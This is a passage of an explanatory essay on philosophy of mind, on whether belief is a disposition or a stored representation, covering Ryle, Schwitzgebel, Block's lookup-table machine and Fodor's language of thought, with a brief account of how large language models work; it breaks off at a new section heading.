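# Is belief a disposition? The dispute in philosophy and cognitive science, and what it implies for AI systems

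## What it means to say that a belief is a disposition

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has when she takes something to be true. In this sense the word does not imply faith or doubt, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that it is the 21st century or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A few philosophers deny that anyone has beliefs, and the rest disagree about what it is to have one. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is just to have certain tendencies to act, feel and reason. Representationalists, who are probably the majority, hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, and that it causes those tendencies.

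Dispositionalists commonly trace their view to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, author of *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Their most prominent representative today is Eric Schwitzgebel of the University of California, Riverside. The two views seldom differ on ordinary human cases, since a person who has the tendencies presumably also has whatever produces them. They can differ on creatures and machines whose insides are unlike ours, which is why the question has come up again over language models.

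### Propositions, attitudes and passing thoughts

The thing a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Philosophers write P for any proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, and belief is one of many. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Somebody else might fear, doubt or believe the same proposition, so a theory of belief has to explain what makes an attitude a belief rather than, say, a hope.

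People go on believing things while they think about something else. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. Philosophers call the belief occurrent when he is thinking it and standing the rest of the time. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) gives the example of Lisa, who can truly be said to think Lincoln was a great president even while she is asleep.

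Many authors call a standing belief a "dispositional belief", which can be confusing because one can accept the term without being a dispositionalist. For a representationalist, Lisa's standing belief is a representation in her memory, and it becomes occurrent when she retrieves it. A dispositionalist holds that her standing belief consists in a pattern of tendencies. This may even imply that a passing thought is not a belief, since a thought that lasts a second is an event and hardly a pattern of tendencies. Schwitzgebel suggests calling the passing thought a judgment and keeping "belief" for the lasting state.

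### Salt, water and beer

A disposition is a property that shows itself under certain conditions. Salt is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve if put in water. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the general form of a disposition as a conditional: if condition C comes about, object O will probably go into state S. C's coming about is the trigger, and O's going into S is the manifestation. For salt, the trigger is being put in water and the manifestation is dissolving.

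As a rule of thumb, an object has the disposition just when the conditional is true of it. The rule has exceptions. For example, a spoonful of salt won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with salt, but it is still soluble. Philosophers allow for such exceptions by saying that dispositions hold *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal.

The stock example in this literature is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will go to the fridge if she wants a beer. This disposition is behavioural because its trigger is her wanting a beer and its manifestation is something she does. She will also feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds no beer. Schwitzgebel calls this a phenomenal disposition because its manifestation is a conscious experience, which she could have without showing it. And if she considers whether there is any beer in the house,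 she will conclude that there is. This disposition is cognitive because its manifestation is another mental state, a conclusion drawn from what she already believes.

The list could go on indefinitely. She would offer a beer to a thirsty guest, and she would answer "yes" if asked directly whether she had any, unless she were stingy with her beer and chose to lie. A person can have such dispositions without acting on them at the moment. Lisa can have every disposition that goes with her view of Lincoln while she is asleep, just as salt is soluble while it sits in the cupboard.

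### The rival theories

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe P is to have the pattern of dispositions characteristic of someone who believes P. Schwitzgebel calls this pattern a dispositional stereotype, and on his version of the view a person can match it more or less closely.

Representationalism is the view that to believe P is to have a mental representation with the content P, stored and available for reasoning. On this view, when a man is asked whether there is beer in the fridge, he retrieves the representation, does a little processing and answers. Jerry Fodor, one of the view's most prominent advocates, thought the representations were sentences in an inner language of thought. Others think they are more like maps.

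Interpretationism, whose two leading proponents are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Suppose that Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls. A physicist's description of her movements would not reveal what these actions have in common, but an observer who supposes that she believes a hurricane may be coming can see a simple pattern in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, for Dennett, having beliefs is nothing more than embodying patterns of this sort. His view is close to dispositionalism. The main difference is that interpretationists consider only behaviour that an outsider could observe, while Schwitzgebel gives private feelings, such as surprise, the same weight as outward behaviour, such as walking to the fridge.

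Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, points out that representationalists are committed to a particular architecture, in which the mind stores contents that match what the person believes, but can stay largely neutral about how far those contents guide behaviour. Dispositionalists can stay neutral about the architecture, but are committed to the claim that beliefs guide behaviour.

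### Functionalism, from common sense and from the laboratory

Many philosophers in several of these camps also call themselves functionalists. Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. That role consists of what typically causes the state, what the state typically causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the analogy of a hard drive. Something is a hard drive if it takes in and gives back data in the right way when connected to a computer, whether it is made of plastic or steel and whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers.

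For belief, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role into inputs, outputs and internal connections. Seeing rain on the window typically causes a person to believe that it is raining. Together with a wish to stay dry, the belief causes her to take an umbrella. Together with the belief that the match never goes ahead in the rain, it causes her to conclude that there will be no match. This description leaves open what kind of thing fills the role, and a representationalist can say that a stored representation does. A dispositionalist can be a functionalist too, of a restricted sort, who defines belief by its effects and treats its usual causes as no part of the definition. (Ryle would not have accepted the label, since he did not think that dispositions cause their manifestations.)

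Functionalists disagree about where the description of the role should come from. Some take it from the common-sense generalisations about belief that everybody uses in dealing with other people. Psychofunctionalists take it from psychology, and hold that a state is a belief because it fits the laws that psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

Some researchers hold that people automatically believe any statement they encounter, and can reject it only afterwards and with effort. If experiments confirmed this, a psychofunctionalist could count it among the facts that make a state a belief. A common-sense functionalist would regard it as an interesting discovery about human believers, but would keep the same definition of belief. A psychofunctionalist therefore cannot yet define belief completely, because the psychology is unfinished.

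### Superficial and deep accounts

Schwitzgebel calls his own view superficial. In his 2012 paper, he defines an account of a property as superficial if it identifies the property with a pattern in some class of surface phenomena, and deep if it identifies the property with something beyond the pattern that presumably explains the pattern.

Schwitzgebel illustrates the difference with cats. Cats have four legs, fur, a heart and kidneys, and they chase small animals. On a superficial account, anything with enough of these features is a cat. On a deep account, a cat must also have a certain DNA structure or evolutionary history. If scattered matter came together by chance into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a cat, the superficial account would count it as a cat, but a deep account that requires feline ancestors would not. In a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will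 Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel adds that one kind of superficialist would accept a copy of a cat's large-scale structure, including its organs, whether or not it had catlike DNA, and another kind might accept robot cats. Which features count as superficial is therefore partly a matter of choice. For belief, he treats behaviour, conscious experience and drawing conclusions as superficial, and brain states and low-level mental architecture as deep.

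Pober and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *When Is a Theory Superficial?*, set out to repair a flaw in the 2012 definition of superficiality. To be poisonous is to cause harm when swallowed. Learning that a man died of poison tells us something about the cause of his death, but much less than learning that he swallowed cyanide, whose chemical structure allows a detailed explanation of what it did to his body. A theory of health that stopped at "poison" and "medicine" should count as superficial. Under the 2012 definition it did not, because poison causes death and is not merely part of the same pattern.

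On the revised definition, an account is superficial if readily observed facts fully settle whether a thing has the property. Such an account may mention causes, as long as it adds no hidden mechanism. Pober and Schwitzgebel distinguish a deep theory by the additional testable predictions it makes. For example, Gregor Mendel's followers could define the genetic material behind a blood type only as whatever causes differences in blood type. Once biologists knew the structure of DNA, they could make many further predictions, any of which might have proved false.

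By this classification, dispositionalism, interpretationism and functionalism based on common sense are superficial accounts of belief. Representationalism is a deep account, and so is psychofunctionalism if the laws of psychology concern anything beneath the surface.

### Two invented agents

Surface and depth normally go together in human beings, so philosophers imagine cases in which they don't. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, invents a visitor from space, Alpha-1. It says that there is beer in the fridge, goes to the fridge when it wants a beer, thinks "there's beer in the fridge" in inner speech, and is surprised if the beer is gone. Nobody knows how its mind works. Now suppose scientists discover that Alpha-1 stores nothing with the content that there is beer in the fridge, and nothing from which that would follow.

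The opposite case is Andi, from Schwitzgebel's 2012 paper. A 22nd-century brain scanner detects a sentence in her memory, in the language of thought, that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". The sentence has no influence on her. She would guess that a newborn giraffe is three feet tall at most, and she would be astonished if a zookeeper told her the true figure. Nobody is threatening her or manipulating her brain, and she understands "three" and "six" as everyone else does.

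| Theory | Does Alpha-1 believe that there is beer in the fridge? | Does Andi believe that giraffes are born six feet tall? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | Yes | No |
| Interpretationism | Yes | No |
| Common-sense functionalism | Yes, if some inner state has the usual causes and effects | No |
| Representationalism | No | Yes, unless the stored sentence must also guide her |
| Psychofunctionalism | Only if its inner states obey the laws of belief | Only if the stored sentence obeys those laws |

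Schwitzgebel thinks that ordinary people would side with the dispositionalist about both agents, and that they would be right. People attribute beliefs to one another because they care what others will do, feel and infer, and in all these respects Alpha-1 is a believer and Andi is not. This argument has some force as a claim about everyday talk, though it rests on his sense of what people would say. It will not persuade someone who thinks that psychologists have to discover what belief is, as chemists had to discover what water is.

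A representationalist can also answer the case of Andi. Most representationalists require that a stored representation be ready for use in inference and planning. Andi's sentence is not, so they can agree that she lacks the belief. Schwitzgebel expects this reply. He looks for the widest gap between storage and dispositions that a given theory still permits, and asks whether an agent with that gap has the belief. The representationalist can close the gap by counting a representation as present whenever the dispositions are, but then her view differs from the dispositionalist's in little besides vocabulary. Alpha-1 is harder for her to answer. She may well be right to doubt that any real creature could behave like that without representations, but that leaves open whether the representations or the behaviour would make it a believer.

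Alpha-1 has experiences, such as feeling surprised. Dispositionalists disagree about whether it would still believe that there is beer in the fridge if it behaved the same way but had no experiences. On a narrow version of the view, which leaves out phenomenal dispositions, it would. Schwitzgebel's wide version includes them, and he concludes that a being with no conscious experience at all could be at best a borderline believer.

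### What a large language model is

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It adds one, then repeats the calculation on the longer text until it has produced a whole answer. The program is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The internal activations are the numbers the units pass along as the model calculates the next word. Unlike the weights,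 they change with the text in the window.

A language model will produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in reply to the right question, although no engineer typed that sentence into its weights. A dispositionalist can begin to investigate whether the model believes it by examining what the model does across many different conversations, whereas a representationalist has to find out whether anything in the weights and activations has that content, and whether the model uses it.

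## Ryle's account of 1949 and the objections to defining belief by behaviour

In the early 1930s, before Ryle, R. B. Braithwaite of Cambridge proposed that to believe a proposition is to have it in mind and to be disposed to act as if it were true. Ryle dropped the requirement that the believer have the proposition in mind. In *The Concept of Mind* he argued that "know" and "believe" do not report anything a person is doing at a particular moment. A man can run for two minutes, rest and start again, but nobody would say that he knew something for two minutes and then rested from knowing it.

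Ryle also compared believing to being a grocer. A baker can be baking now, but a grocer is never "grocing". He is selling sugar, weighing tea or wrapping butter. Ryle thought that believing likewise shows itself in many kinds of activity, none of which is the believing itself. Philosophers who miss this look for a special act or state of belief, and when they cannot observe one in other people, they suppose it must be hidden in the mind. Ryle compared this to seeing a solicitor only draft wills and defend clients, and concluding that he must do his "solicitoring" behind locked doors.

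Ryle's example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects to people who deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines possible disasters and warns other skaters. According to Ryle, these responses have in common that the phrase "thin ice" would appear in a description of each.

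Ryle held that a statement about someone's dispositions lets us predict what they will do. If we know that a glass is brittle, we can expect it to break when a stone hits it. But the stone, not the brittleness, explains why the glass broke when it did. Similarly, if we are told what a skater believes, we learn what to expect of him, not that some hidden event has occurred.

### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

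The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* gives the usual reading that Ryle argued for philosophical behaviourism to replace Descartes's division between mind and body. Philosophical behaviourists hold that statements about minds can be reduced to statements about what people do and would do.

The skater example does not fit this reading very well, because other people can see him shudder but can't see him imagining disasters. Ryle also says outright that believing the ice is thin includes being prone to certain feelings. Schwitzgebel points to further passages, about talking silently to oneself and having tunes run through one's head, and claims Ryle as the first, though wavering, advocate of his own view.

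Ryle wavered. Elsewhere in the book he denies that moods and motives are experiences, and says that a person discovers his own in much the same way as he discovers other people's. Stuart Hampshire, one of his first critics, complained in 1950 of an "ambiguity of purpose". Ryle seems to have included more than outward behaviour in his list for belief, without ever settling how much the inner items mattered. The objections below target a stricter view, on which only the outward items count.

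### Ben, Carla and the umbrella

The best-known objection, which Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both published in 1957, is that what a belief leads someone to do depends on what she wants and what else she believes. In Chisholm's example, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and isn't too confused about the way. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), judged this probably the most influential argument against behaviourism.

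Someone who wants to get wet may leave his umbrella at home even though he believes that it is raining as firmly as someone who takes one. So a behaviourist can't define believing that it is raining as being disposed to take an umbrella when going out.

The behaviourist can amend the definition to say that to believe it is raining is to be disposed to take an umbrella if one wants to stay dry. But wanting to stay dry is also a mental state, so he must define it by behaviour too. The obvious definition is that to want to stay dry is to be disposed to take an umbrella if one believes it is raining. This is circular, because it uses the belief he was trying to define.

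Carla also leaves her umbrella at home that morning. She wants to stay dry, but she hasn't looked outside and believes that it isn't raining. Ben believes that it is raining and wants to get wet, so they do the same thing despite having opposite beliefs. An observer who doesn't know what they want can't tell from this what they believe. The observer could ask them, but Ben will say "it's raining" only if he wants to tell the truth and believes that those words mean that it is raining. What he says therefore depends on his other attitudes, just as his decision about the umbrella does.

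The objection applies to Ryle's skater too. A man who believed that the ice was thin and hoped to fall through it would not skate warily. Ryle came close to noticing this when he wrote that a man who knows the ice is thin, and who "also cares" whether it is, will tend to act like the man who believes it. But he did not add the condition about caring to his account of belief.

It is also hard to describe the behaviour without mentioning the mind. Block observed in another paper that the same movements may be throwing if they have one mental cause, and a dance to get ants off if they have another. "Taking an umbrella" also describes movements partly by their mental cause, since someone who picks up an umbrella thinking it is a walking stick makes the same movements.

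### Stalnaker's paired definition

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, a person desires P if she is disposed to do things that would tend to make P come about, supposing her beliefs were true. She believes P if she is disposed to do things that would tend to get her what she wants, supposing P and her other beliefs were true.

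Taking an umbrella would tend to keep Ann dry if it were raining and umbrellas kept off rain, so her action fits a desire to stay dry combined with the beliefs that it is raining and that umbrellas keep off rain. Ben leaves his umbrella at home, which fits the same beliefs combined with a desire to get wet. Stalnaker asks which beliefs and desires, taken together, match everything the person is disposed to do, and does not try to define either attitude without the other.

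This answers the charge of circularity, but more than one set of beliefs and desires may fit the same behaviour. Suppose Dora takes an umbrella whenever it rains. We would naturally say that she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off rain. Her behaviour would make just as much sense if she wanted to be soaked and believed that umbrellas draw rain onto whoever holds them. If she dries her hair when she gets home, we can keep the second explanation by adding that she believes towels make hair wetter. A change in the desires we attribute to her can be offset by a change in the beliefs, just as x + y = 10 still holds if x rises and y falls by the same amount.

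Nothing in the two halves of the definition rules out the second description of Dora, though nobody would take it seriously. A dispositionalist could rule it out by requiring that people's beliefs be sensible given what they have seen. He would then be close to the interpretationists, who attribute the beliefs that make the best sense of a person. If he instead required that a belief have the usual causes, such as watching what umbrellas do, he would be an ordinary functionalist. Dora's relief when she arrives dry would probably rule it out too, but relief is a feeling, and Stalnaker's definition mentions only action.

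Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that the definition is also so broad that even a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, could count as having beliefs, provided that it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals.

### Super-Spartans and weather watchers

If behaviour depends on a whole group of mental states, different groups might produce the same behaviour. According to Block, this idea is the source of a second family of objections, which are about perfect actors. The most famous examples are Hilary Putnam's super-Spartans, from the 1960s. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat. If they mention their pain at all, they do so in a pleasant voice. Putnam then imagined a later stage at which they no longer even admit to being in pain,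 though one of them may still think to himself that he can't stand another minute.

Putnam concluded that the statement that someone is in pain does not entail any statement about behaviour, even one qualified by "normally" or "probably". Block adds that perfect pretenders could behave as if they were in pain when they were not. He thinks this case and Putnam's together show that a disposition to pain behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

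Schwitzgebel answered Putnam in 2017 by imagining a planet with only one small patch of water. To keep it pure, the inhabitants have devised membranes that close around a sugar cube as soon as it falls in, and beams that knock every stray molecule back into place. Sugar never dissolves there, but it would be absurd to conclude that solubility is not a disposition. The sugar is soluble, and the membranes and beams stop it from dissolving. In the same way, the super-Spartans' determination to hide their pain stops them from wincing.

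This is a good answer to the argument as Putnam stated it. Putnam did consider the word "normally", but he seems to have taken it to mean "usually", and super-Spartans usually hide pain. Schwitzgebel uses the word in a sense that allows a generalisation to hold even when most cases are exceptions. Physicists, for example, keep the generalisation that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, although air resistance prevents most objects from doing so exactly. Schwitzgebel was defending dispositional accounts in general, and does not himself hold a dispositional account of pain.

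Galen Strawson's weather watchers (1994) are a harder case than the super-Spartans, and they concern belief directly. They are an imaginary species with beliefs and desires about the weather but constitutionally incapable of acting on them. The case is harder because a super-Spartan would cry out if he stopped caring about his dignity, whereas a weather watcher is not suppressing any behaviour and would not move whatever she came to believe or want.

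A behaviourist might reply that the weather watcher would put up an umbrella if she had arms, but that is a fact about a different sort of creature. Block notes in a footnote that surgeons might conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, and he could then have borne children, but it doesn't follow that the actual Carter has the capacity to bear children. Similarly, putting up an umbrella seems to be a capacity the weather watcher might have had, not one she has.

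Schwitzgebel replies that the weather watchers still have the inner dispositions that go with belief. One who expects rain will be surprised by a clear sky and will conclude that the ground is going to be wet. If they lacked these dispositions too, he says, there would be no reason to think that they believed anything. This reply seems right, but only a dispositionalist who counts more than behaviour can give it. Such a dispositionalist may not need to count feelings such as surprise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrow dispositionalist, who counts cognitive dispositions but not phenomenal ones, can answer objections of this kind equally well, because the weather watcher's disposition to draw conclusions is enough.

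### Block's machine

Block also imagined the opposite case, in which all the right behaviour occurs without a mind. He was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, and he started from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

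Block began by improving the test on the behaviourist's behalf, because judges are too easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

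He chose the word "capacity" to avoid the earlier objections. A paralysed person, or an intelligent person pretending to be stupid, has no disposition to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to do so. Perfect pretenders also seem to pose no problem for the definition, since anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent.

Block then described a machine that meets the definition. Two parties can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Programmers write out every conversation in which all the second party's remarks are sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When somebody types a first sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the second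 sentence. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any joke it makes is one that a programmer thought of beforehand. He compares it with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we find this out, we stop treating his play as evidence that he is clever.

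Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. It allows for thinkers that work differently from human beings. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us, and then learned that their minds processed information quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Block objected to the machine because its processing is so elementary.

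The same example also counts against a behavioural definition of belief. If someone asks the machine whether there is beer in the fridge, it gives Aunt Bertha's answer, and it answers any further question about the beer sensibly. If the right verbal behaviour were sufficient for belief, the machine would believe that there was beer in the fridge. Requiring the machine to fetch a beer as well would not save the definition. Block argued that an intelligent creature could have eyes that delivered only coarse pictures made of dots, like photographs in a newspaper. It could see only a finite number of scenes in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each of them in a robot.

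### Replies to Block

Many people first object that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself supposed that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time and arrived at a table with about 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries. The volume of the observable universe is only about 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is vastly smaller than an atom.

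Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were analysing a concept, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such an analysis. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot objected in 2009 that Turing had never offered a definition. He claimed only that a machine that did well in the test would in fact be thinking, and a machine that can't exist in our universe doesn't refute that.

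Both points seem correct, and they apply to different people. Someone who treats good conversation as evidence of thought can ignore Block's machine, because she will never meet one. A dispositionalist claims that belief is nothing more than a pattern of dispositions, and he supports the claim with invented creatures such as Alpha-1, so he can't object that Block's machine is invented.

Daniel Dennett suggested that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the computing needed. Block answered that Dennett had conceded the point, because this is a condition on the system's inner processing.

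Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) offers a reply more favourable to behaviourism. Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is not intelligent, but thinks that its linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not its inner workings. It says only what others have told it in advance to say, like a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. Whether this rescues behaviourism depends on whether "behaviour" includes where the words came from, since that is the only difference between the suitor's words and a poet's.

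McDermott questions whether the machine is as unintelligent as it seems. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind and converses as a person does. Programmers often speed up a program by computing answers in advance and storing them. In principle, one could apply such changes automatically and repeatedly until only a huge table remained, which would give the same replies as the original, at least for an hour. McDermott argues that if we credit the original with thoughts, we can't simply assume that the table has none. He stipulates that the table must not be made by people acting out all the conversations, because it would then be a recording of the actors' thoughts.

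This weakens Block's argument without showing that the table thinks. Block would presumably answer that the table's origin makes no difference. He says his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because it only matches strings of letters. McDermott thinks that focusing on the simple look-up routine is misleading and that one should consider the table as a whole. Neither has a theory of what makes processing rich enough for thought, and Block admits that he lacks one.

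### How far each objection reaches

The weather watchers and Block's machine are objections to defining belief by outward behaviour. A dispositionalist who also counts feelings and inferences can say that the weather watchers have beliefs, and can usually say that Block's machine has none, since it presumably feels no surprise and draws no conclusions. But the dispositionalist has to be careful about what counts as an inference. If any process that leads to the right next sentence is an inference, then the machine makes inferences too, and including them in the definition does not help to exclude it.

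Chisholm and Geach's point applies to feelings as much as to behaviour. A woman who believes there is beer in the fridge will be surprised to find none only if she believes she is looking in the right fridge, and disappointed only if she wanted a beer. Every dispositional account therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, or cover them with the phrase "other things being equal".

The phrase "other things being equal" raises a problem, because the dispositionalist has to distinguish a blocked disposition from an absent one. If Joe denies that he has any beer because a gunman is threatening him, his denial doesn't count against his believing that he has some, though it probably would without such a reason. Schwitzgebel considers the rule that a failure to show the disposition is excusable when it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances, but concludes that this only restates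 "other things being equal". He thinks that people have to rely on practised judgment here, as scientists do with their own generalisations.

He accepts the circularity as well. He says it would defeat only an attempt to replace all talk of belief with talk of something else. His own aim is to say when a particular person has a particular belief, and for that he can mention her other beliefs and desires freely. Behaviourists wanted an account that could explain what beliefs are to somebody who doubted that there were any, and his cannot do that.

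## Belief as a stored representation, 1975 to 1990

Chisholm and Geach had argued that what a belief leads a person to do depends on her desires and her other beliefs. One response is to treat beliefs as inner states that combine to produce effects, rather than define beliefs by those effects. Jerry Fodor did this in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* counts him, with Hilary Putnam and Noam Chomsky, among the influential critics of behaviourism in the 1960s.

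Fodor's main argument in 1975 was that psychologists already relied on mental representations. Aydede's *Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists the models he had in mind, which covered perception, concept learning and decision-making. In the decision-making models, a person represents the actions open to her, works out what each would lead to, and picks one according to her preferences. If people compute in this way, they must have mental representations to compute with. Fodor therefore offered his theory as an empirical hypothesis about the mind, not an analysis of what people mean by "belief".

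### Fodor's two claims

Fodor restated the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987), the first chapter of which appears in Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology*. He begins with a puzzle about reasoning. A belief has both a content and effects. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of something Claudius did, and it causes Hamlet to treat his mother badly. When one thought causes another, their contents usually fit together. In a story that Fodor quotes, Sherlock Holmes notices that a bell-rope is a dummy, that it hangs from a ventilator, and that the bed below it is clamped to the floor. He thinks of a snake, remembers that the doctor keeps snakes, and concludes that the doctor did it. This is both a history of what went on in Holmes's head and an argument that he expects to convince Watson.

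The puzzle is how a physical brain could do this, since physical causes don't respond to meanings. Some earlier psychologists held that one idea brings another to mind because the two have often occurred together. That may explain why thinking of salt makes people think of pepper, but it doesn't explain how people infer one thing from another.

In his solution, Fodor claims that to believe P is to have a mental representation that means P and to be related to it in the way characteristic of belief. This relation is computational, meaning it depends on what the mind's processes do with the representation. He also claims that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations.

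He added that the representations are built like sentences. Their parts correspond to concepts, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. This is the language of thought, or Mentalese. Fodor thought it was distinct from English and every other language that people speak. He also thought it was innate, partly because he held that children learn their first language by forming hypotheses about what its sentences mean, and they would need a medium for those hypotheses.

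### One inference, step by step

Suppose Ann believes that if the fridge is unplugged, the beer is warm. We can say that she has stored the mental sentence IF THE FRIDGE IS UNPLUGGED THEN THE BEER IS WARM. Now she sees the plug lying on the floor, and her perceptual system adds THE FRIDGE IS UNPLUGGED.

A mechanism in Ann's mind searches for pairs of stored sentences in which one has the form IF P THEN Q and the other is P. It compares the words between IF and THEN with the new sentence and finds that they match. It then copies the words after THEN and stores them as a separate sentence, so Ann now believes that the beer is warm.

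The mechanism responds only to the form of the sentences, not to what they say about fridges or beer, and would do the same with any other P and Q. Yet it never derives a false belief from true ones. "If P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, so if Ann's two original beliefs are true, the new one must be true as well. Fodor compares a mental sentence to a key, whose shape determines which locks it will open. In a computer, the "shape" of a sentence is an electrical state, and in a brain it would presumably be some property of the neurons.

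This is only one rule of inference, but two results in mathematical logic suggested that the method could cover much more reasoning. In 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that, in a large and important part of logic, rules that consider only the form of sentences are enough to derive every valid conclusion. Alan Turing then showed that a very simple machine could apply rules of this kind. Together, these results show how a physical device could reason correctly even if nothing inside it understands the symbols.

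However, the results concern deduction, and most everyday reasoning is not deductive. Holmes's premises could all be true even if the doctor were innocent. Aydede says that extending the method to all good reasoning would be a major achievement, which implies that nobody had done it. Fodor's theory also does not explain why the symbol FRIDGE means fridge. Aydede describes this as the usual division of labour, in which the language of thought explains how a sentence gets its meaning from its words, and another theory has to explain how the words get their meanings.

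### The belief box

Ann might want the fridge to be unplugged, perhaps so she can clean it, without believing that it is. She shouldn't then conclude that the beer is warm, so the mechanism has to treat a sentence differently depending on whether she believes it or only wants it to be true.

Stephen Schiffer introduced a convenient way of talking about this in 1981. When Ann believes that the fridge is unplugged, she has a sentence with that meaning in her "belief box". When she wants it to be unplugged, she has the same sentence in her "desire box". The boxes stand for the roles a sentence can play, not for places in the brain. A sentence in the belief box, for example, serves as a premise in reasoning and guides action in light of what the person wants.

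The metaphor's main purpose was to separate the attitude from the content. Anyone who can believe that the fridge is unplugged can also deny it, doubt it, hope for it or want it. This is easy to explain if each attitude is a different relation to the same representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, regret that the phrase suggests a single container holding everything a person believes. They hold that the metaphor was never a claim about how memory is organised, and they think that people keep beliefs in several separate stores.

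### Tigers, mice and phrase books

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument on what they called systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. For example, someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger.

If thoughts are built like sentences, we should expect systematicity. A person who thinks that the tiger sees the mouse must have the concepts TIGER, SEES and MOUSE and a way of combining them, and she needs nothing more to think that the mouse sees the tiger. If thoughts had no parts, she would have to acquire each one separately, and there ought to be people who could think one and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared acquiring thoughts separately to learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can learn to ask for coffee with milk and sugar without being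 able to say anything else in Turkish, but nobody knows their native language this way.

Inference shows the same pattern. We don't meet people who can infer that it is cold from "it is cold and wet" but not from "it is cold and wet and dark". A mechanism that works on the form of sentences would handle both inferences.

The argument from productivity is about the number of thoughts a person can have. With ten nouns and ten verbs, you can make a thousand sentences of the pattern "the tiger sees the mouse". If you can also put one sentence inside another, as in "Ben doubts that the tiger sees the mouse", there is no longest sentence, so the number is unlimited. People readily understand sentences they have never met, such as Aydede's example about a lake of melted gold on the dark side of the moon. A finite brain can't store an unlimited number of ready-made thoughts, but it can store a limited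 stock of concepts and some rules for combining them.

Nobody has more than a finite number of thoughts, so the argument from productivity depends on an idealisation that a critic might reject. Systematicity does not depend on it, which makes it the stronger argument. It shows fairly convincingly that thoughts have parts that can recur in different arrangements. It is less clear that the arrangements must be like sentences, since anyone who can draw a map with the church north of the river can also draw one with the river north of the church. Both arguments are about the ability to have thoughts, so a dispositionalist can grant that people think in Mentalese and still deny that believing something consists in having a Mentalese sentence stored.

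### Dennett's chess program and the zebras

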